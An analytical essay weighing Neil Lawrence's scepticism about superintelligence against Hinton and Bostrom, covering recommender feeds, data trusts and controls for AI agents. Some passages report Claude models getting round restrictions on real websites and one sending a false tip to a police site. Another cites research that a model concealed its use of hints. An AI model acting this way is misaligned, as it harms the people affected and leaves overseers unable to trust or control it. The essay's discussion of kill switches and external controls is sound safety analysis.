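In the 2017 paper, Lawrence wrote that people fear a sentient machine whose goals differ from ours, and cited Bostrom's book. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on sentience, the capacity to feel, because a machine with no feelings could pursue the wrong goal just as effectively. Lawrence himself concluded that non-sentient systems are the ones to fear, so he and Bostrom agree on this point. He thinks System Zero is already doing serious harm by pursuing simple goals such as clicks. He therefore accepts that a system with a crude goal can have great influence, and denies only that it can have superior intelligence.

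### Hinton's opposite conclusion

According to Çıtak (2024), Lawrence believes that people shouldn't compare AI with human intelligence at all. That is an odd position, because he has spent years comparing the two by their embodiment factors. His more careful claim is that the gap in bandwidth makes them different in kind, so machine intelligence can't simply be a more advanced form of human intelligence.

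Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, starts from the same gap. In a lecture at Queen's University in January 2026, he argued that digital computation is inherently better than biological computation and that this makes superintelligence inevitable, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). A large part of his case is that copies of a network can pool what they learn by averaging their parameters.

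Computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can. A network with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 trillion bits. A fast link between chips can move that in about a quarter of a second, while a person communicating at 100 bits a second would need roughly 500 years. MIRI made a similar point earlier, in its reply to Cegłowski, when it imagined a rack of servers as several villages of Einsteins in which any insight quickly reaches everyone.

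Lawrence himself told Hg that computers can communicate some 300 million times faster than people. But he concludes that machines will lack the kind of intelligence that people developed to cope with slow communication, while Hinton's argument suggests that they can do without it. Hinton's argument is stronger, at least on the question of power, because engineers can slow a machine's connection if a task needs it, but nobody can speed up human speech by a factor of a million.

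Lawrence has come closest to an answer in telling Koetsier that machines have the speed but people have the complexity. Similarly, he said, human conversation is extremely fast compared with evolution, but ecosystems are far more complex than human culture, and people have damaged them without understanding how they work. He thinks machines could damage human culture in the same way if people hand too many decisions to them.

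This comparison is not a very comforting answer to Hinton. It puts people in the position of the ecosystem, and humans have wiped out many species without meaning to or understanding them. Complexity didn't protect those species. Lawrence wants the comparison to replace fears of superintelligence with a slower, less dramatic danger, but it also describes how a fast, ignorant newcomer could cause extinctions.

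He also told Koetsier that the idea of existential risk "conflates two things": great inequalities of power and decisions made automatically. Both are already harmful, he said, and he expects the fragility they create to overwhelm society before any superintelligence appears. He pointed to CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update disabled computers around the world in July 2024. Separating the two problems is useful because governments can work on each now, but it doesn't make the combination any safer. The CrowdStrike failure also didn't stop anyone from building more powerful AI.

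### The evidence from autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

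This counts against some of what Lawrence wrote in 2016. He attributed the AI successes of that time to more computing power and data, and called IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a fancy search engine. A search engine can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written. He also argued that faster machines can't keep up with problems whose complexity grows exponentially. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have checked them one by one, but they found a proof anyway. Exponential complexity evidently doesn't limit machines to the level of human ability.

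Lawrence had added that machines could outperform people and still be comprehensible to them. Reading the original proof at a line a second would take more than six months without sleep. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading that version at the same impossible pace would take less than a day. So people may well come to understand the result, but only some time after it was proved.

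The vehicle argument still holds, because one proof is little evidence that AI can do the other things people do. Lawrence complained to Koetsier that AI keeps succeeding at things intellectuals admire, such as chess, while making little progress on the skills of a quarterback like Patrick Mahomes. Mathematics fits that pattern. The limit on forecasting also still holds, because prime numbers, unlike forecasts, don't depend on noisy measurements.

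Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) bears on suspended judgment. The company reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

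By Lawrence's account, an intelligent system should hold back when in doubt, and a barrier is a good reason to doubt whether to continue. He could reply that these models weren't intelligent enough, and the one that sent the false tip was small. Claude's part in the Riemann proof doesn't show otherwise, because a different version may have done that work. He could also define intelligence to include restraint. Any superintelligence would then be restrained, but that wouldn't show whether the machines companies build are restrained.

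The incidents show that a system can have a habit of getting past obstacles to finish a task, even if no one intended it. They don't show that Claude has a single crude goal or wants resources for their own sake, and this habit is very different from a plan to take over the world.

### What Lawrence says now

Lawrence gave his fullest recent account of AGI and superintelligence to Hg. He called AI technology extraordinary but AGI nonsense, a word also in the headline of New Scientist's *Neil Lawrence interview*. He described belief in superintelligence as stupid, then tried "naive" instead, and said that "pretty much no one" in his field holds it. Nine months later, in September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned of an existential threat. Headlines that month included Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. At the end of the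 month, the Health Foundation brought Lawrence in to discuss AI in health care.

Michael Jordan of Berkeley, one of the most influential researchers in machine learning, holds a similar view. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that letting it dominate public debate is very harmful, but he wouldn't go as far as "absurd". The claim of "pretty much no one" is plainly wrong, since MIRI lists Hinton, Stuart Russell, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Shane Legg among the researchers who take the subject seriously. Legg works at DeepMind, which funded Lawrence's chair.

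Lawrence also told Hg that technology executives promote AGI to protect their businesses from competition. That may be true of some executives, but it doesn't explain why a researcher would resign to warn about it. Jordan says the young people who leave these companies get attention and feel virtuous, and usually have their stock options already. Neither man's claim about motives shows that the warnings are false.

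The charge of distraction is more substantial. Lawrence worries that a small firm will hear that superintelligence will soon make its work meaningless, and so see no point in improving what it does today. MIRI, by contrast, expects attention to one danger of AI to draw attention to the others. Both are guesses about how people react, and neither Lawrence nor MIRI offers measurements.

On the podcast, Lawrence dismissed superintelligence mainly on the grounds that a piece of silicon will never be the same as a human being. Most people would agree, and Hinton could too, since he called his Queen's lecture *Living with Alien Beings*. Bostrom's definition, though, depends on whether a machine can outperform people, and a machine could do that without being anything like them.

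## What he fears instead and how he would govern it

The programs that make up System Zero are much simpler than the machines Bostrom describes. They choose which post, advert or video someone sees next. Lawrence explained in his 2017 paper how they come to steer people.

### How System Zero works

A website records what its users open, how long they stay and what they skip. A model fitted to these records predicts how each user will respond to something new. The company also tests two versions of a page on different groups and keeps the one that holds attention better. Users' reactions to the changed feed become data for the next round.

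Experiments like these can need enormous numbers of people. Suppose 5% of visitors click a link, and a designer wants to know whether a new layout raises that to 5.1%. A common rule of thumb for the size of each group is

people needed ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

where *p* is the click rate and *d* is the difference the designer hopes to detect. That comes to 760,000 people per group. A local newspaper could never run this experiment, but a network with a billion users could run over 600 at once without using anybody twice. The company doesn't need to know why a change works, either. Lawrence points out that machines can find people's weaknesses by experiment and still be unable to explain what they found.

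He places System Zero underneath Kahneman's two systems. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt compared slow System 2 to a rider and fast System 1 to an elephant that wanders off despite the rider's plans. Lawrence adds System Zero as a turtle that carries them both while the rider still feels in control. Because most clicks are quick, the feed learns mainly from System 1. Someone may sincerely intend to read both sides of an argument but click on the article that agrees with them, and the site records only the click. System Zero is therefore "fully aligned with what we want, but not what we aspire to". This results in fake news and like-minded crowds without anyone having to plan them.

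This is also why Lawrence connects privacy with freedom. People normally keep some motives to themselves, which makes them harder to predict and manage, but a program that tracks enough of their behaviour can predict them anyway.

Lawrence proposes three remedies. He wants the public to understand how privacy protects freedom, and researchers to study human biases so that engineers can respect those biases rather than exploit them. He also wants machines with enough self-awareness to explain and justify their actions in human terms, "not so it rises against us, but so that it works with us".

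*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that education can help against at least one kind of influence. Studying biases is less reassuring, because a company can use the same research to exploit those biases, and Lawrence himself blames the profit motive. Chatbots now give fluent explanations, but not always truthful ones. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints at the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this only about a quarter of the time. Such a machine could join people's mental plays, as Lawrence hoped, and still mislead them about why it acted.

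### What experiments have found

There is good evidence that feeds serve users' impulses at the expense of their considered aims. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked about 800 Twitter users to judge posts from their personalised feeds and from chronological feeds. The algorithm favoured angry posts and attacks on political opponents, and users didn't prefer the political posts it picked. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feeds contained less anger but may have become more of an echo chamber. That possibility is a difficulty for Lawrence's view that people want, at a deeper level, to overcome their prejudices.

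Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, tested whether feeds change people, using 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension found posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For ten days it moved these posts down the feeds of some randomly chosen users and up the feeds of others. Feelings towards the other party became warmer by about two points on a 100-point scale when the posts were moved down, and colder by about the same amount when they were moved up.

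A longer experiment, reported in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026), found a more lasting effect. It randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a time-ordered one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several questions, but switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers attribute this to people following conservative activists because of the algorithm and continuing to follow them afterwards. This fits Lawrence's claim that System Zero works by changing the company people keep.

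*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

This counts against the idea that influence works best when nobody notices it, but it is weaker evidence about feeds. A chatbot that waits for a subject to come up has few chances to influence anyone, whereas a feed chooses everything on the screen, often for years, and shows what friends approve of. A feed can also do what Lawrence fears without changing anyone's opinions, just by keeping people scrolling when they meant to go to bed.

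The experiments on X are a better guide. They found real but modest effects, which don't justify Lawrence's picture of a turtle carrying everyone off in a new direction. His later worry about machines that hold conversations has more support. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

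### The companies that hold the data

Only a company with a vast number of users can run System Zero at full strength, so Lawrence's fear of the software is also a fear of its owners. Engelsberg Ideas' *What will remain of us if the machines take over?* quotes him as saying that the digital oligarchy gets its power from "the aggregation of our personal data". The word "oligarchy" comes from his 2015 comparison with the Bank of St George in Genoa. In *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy*, Lawrence pointed out that Christopher Columbus could withdraw the money he kept there, but people had no such power over their data. He asked for a right to delete it and a way to find out which data a recommendation was based on.

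The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients for Streams, an app that warned doctors about acute kidney injury. Lawrence criticised the deal in the *Guardian* in May 2016. He had already watched the government mishandle care.data, a plan to collect patients' records from family doctors, and he told Hg that this helped turn him towards digital rights. He had seen an enormous opportunity for health in the plan, so he objected to how institutions shared data, not to sharing itself.

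In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, partly because it hadn't informed patients properly. It didn't fine the hospital. A former patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million people affected. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024, largely because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single case. This left them with no practical way to jointly enforce their rights over their records.

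Lawrence has since made his complaint about the industry in the *Sunday Times*, under the headline "Our lives may be enhanced by AI, but Big Tech just sees dollar signs". A *Times* headline reported his warning not to expect AI to "just fix everything". But personal data now explains less of the industry's power than it did in 2015. Companies trained their language models largely on public text, and the scarce inputs are chips, electricity and money. People who withdrew their data would weaken an advertising business far more than they would weaken a company that trains language models.

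### Data trusts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in 2018, gave people a right to erasure much like the one Lawrence had wanted. But one person using that right has little effect on a company with a billion users. In *Bottom-Up Data Trusts* (2019), Lawrence and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix proposed a way for people to combine such rights.

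By then Lawrence had changed his mind about data ownership. In 2015 he wanted better models of it, but in 2019 he and Delacroix argued that it was the wrong answer. Columbus's coins left the bank when he withdrew them, but a company can keep a copy of somebody's data. Some data also concerns several people. In 2015 Lawrence gave the example that he and his wife could not share their genetic information without revealing some of their children's.

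Members of a data trust hand over their legal rights over their data, such as the rights to see, move or erase it. The trustees use those rights on the members' behalf, under the terms on which they joined. Trustees owe the members undivided loyalty, so they can't favour a company that wants the data, and members can take them to court if they do. One trust might share generously with medical researchers, while another might refuse nearly everyone. A member who disagreed could leave, take back their rights and join a different trust.

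Suppose 100,000 customers of a supermarket belong to a trust and the supermarket starts selling their shopping records to insurers. The trustees could demand that it stop and threaten 100,000 erasure requests if it refused, which no single customer could do. However, erasing a person's records does not easily remove what a trained model has already learned from them.

The Open Data Institute, a London non-profit, ran three early pilots with government support in 2018 and 2019, on wildlife crime, food waste and city data in Greenwich. The pilots were short studies of what a trust might do, and lawyers on the project concluded that trust law was a poor fit. Delacroix and Lawrence disputed this in their paper. They then helped lead the Data Trusts Initiative, which backed pilots for residents of Brixham in Devon, for a study of Scottish children and for patients' records at general practices.

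The general-practice pilot addressed the problem behind the Royal Free case. In 2021 more than a million people in England opted out of sharing their health data after the government announced another plan to collect it. The pilot explored whether patients might share their records if trustees were in charge. Together the pilots produced useful legal designs and consultations, but not a trust large enough to bargain with a technology company.

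One reason is cost, because trustees need lawyers and engineers and take on personal liability. A modest budget of £1 million a year would require 200,000 members paying £5 each, and charging the companies that use the data would test the trustees' loyalty to members. A small trust has little bargaining power, so people have little reason to join, and many of those who most need protection never read a privacy notice. Enforcement is also difficult. The EU's Data Governance Act treats GDPR rights as personal rights that people can't waive, so trustees may have to act on a permission that each member can cancel. They also have to find out what a company is doing with the data before they can object.

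### What the public asks for

Lawrence thinks members of the public have better priorities than technology executives. He helps to organise public dialogues in which professional moderators bring together a varied group of residents to discuss how they want public services to use AI. According to Hg, he finds that they consistently ask for better health care, education, social care and security, and that the technology consistently fails to deliver in those areas. In *How Do We Cope with Rapid Change Like AI/ML?*, Lawrence (2024) quotes a participant in Liverpool who wanted AI to be "like a co-pilot to someone".

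The dialogues are good evidence of what people want from public services, but poor evidence that the public isn't worried about extinction. The 2024 sessions were about government policy priorities, and one in Cambridge was about local services, so participants would naturally talk about those subjects more than about rogue machines.

ai@cam's *Neil Lawrence* (2024) summarises a *Financial Times* article in which Lawrence called for a "tighter mapping" between what people want and what innovators deliver. One example was technology that frees a nurse to spend more time with patients. He wants nurses and teachers to help design such tools. In support of this, the University of Cambridge cites the Post Office scandal, in which managers trusted faulty accounting software over the people who used it. Montgomery and Lawrence propose universities as neutral places for this work.

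"Consistently fail" is too strong, though. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that in the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. But reading scans is an unusually well-defined task, with clear images and a known answer. Lawrence's complaint is fairer in social care, which has few tasks like that.

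### Agentic debt

Software engineers use "technical debt" to mean the future trouble a team creates by building a system that is hard to maintain. Intellectual debt builds up when nobody can explain how a system works. In *Agentic AI and Security*, Lawrence (2026) adds agentic debt, which organisations build up when they delegate work to AI agents without making clear who has authority, what evidence an action needs and how to undo it.

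The debt can stay hidden because much of an organisation's judgment is unwritten. A clerk who approves refunds may know to send one kind of claim to a manager, even though the rules let the clerk approve it. If an AI agent takes over the job and nobody has written this practice down, refunds will go through faster, but the manager will stop seeing those claims and nobody will notice a problem until a fraud turns up.

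Lawrence proposes writing down the unwritten rules, starting with exceptions and escalations. He would give agents only the access they need, make their actions reversible and log the evidence for each one. Some emergency measures, such as cutting off an infected computer, can run at machine speed if approved in advance, but a person should approve the repair. *Intellectual Debt in the Agent Era* adds rate limits and kill switches.

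In *Agentic Security at Trent*, a talk to the security company he co-founded, Lawrence (2026) also proposes giving every task a time limit. An agent that runs out of time must either finish with evidence or declare "I don't know", which stops the work and calls a person. Choosing the limit means weighing interruptions against wasted computing and risk. Suppose an agent checking 100 security alerts passes 20 to an analyst with a five-minute limit, but only five with a 30-minute limit. If each interruption costs £10, the longer limit saves £150 before computing costs. But if one of the slow alerts is a real break-in, an intruder with 25 extra minutes could easily do more than £150 of damage.

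A clock doesn't depend on the agent recognising its own ignorance, but it won't catch an agent that is quickly and confidently wrong. An "I don't know" rule is no use if the agent gets round it, as Claude got round restrictions in most of the incidents Anthropic reported. Controls therefore have to be outside the agent, where it can't change them.

### Whether extinction talk is a distraction

People who fear extinction want many of the same controls, yet Lawrence has long treated their warnings as a distraction. On 6 June 2023, he wrote to Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, to warn against "simplistic narratives around existential threats" (Lawrence, 2023). A week earlier, hundreds of researchers and executives, including DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, had signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lawrence preferred to discuss remedies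 already under way, including bills on online safety and digital markets, and data intermediaries such as data trusts.

Ball (2026) makes the same charge more rudely in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. By that standard, Lawrence would also be less reliable, because he worked for Amazon and co-founded an AI company.

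The usual reply is that governments can deal with both kinds of risk, and Britain's record partly supports each side. The online safety bill became law in October 2023, days before the government hosted a summit on extreme risks from AI, and the digital markets bill followed in May 2024. But in September 2023, according to Recorded Future News, ministers quietly closed the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board, which Lawrence was chairing when he wrote his letter. By then they had promised £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI.

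In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments in which they showed 10,800 people headlines about catastrophe from AI, AI's immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with. This supports Lawrence's priorities and undermines his fear that the public will forget them.

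His argument applies better to decision-makers than to survey respondents, who can tick "very concerned" for two risks at once. A parliamentary committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend the same day on hospital software. Lawrence told Hg that leaders have "limited attention like everyone else", and his account of human bandwidth explains why giving them another briefing paper doesn't help much.

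How much this matters depends on the decision. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, respond to AI companies' own warnings about existential risk by arguing that the public should demand more from them than promises of growth. Lawmakers could require audit trails and kill switches for AI agents without first agreeing on which danger they fear most. But they have to choose when the same money could pay for either nurses' software or research into AI systems that deceive their developers.
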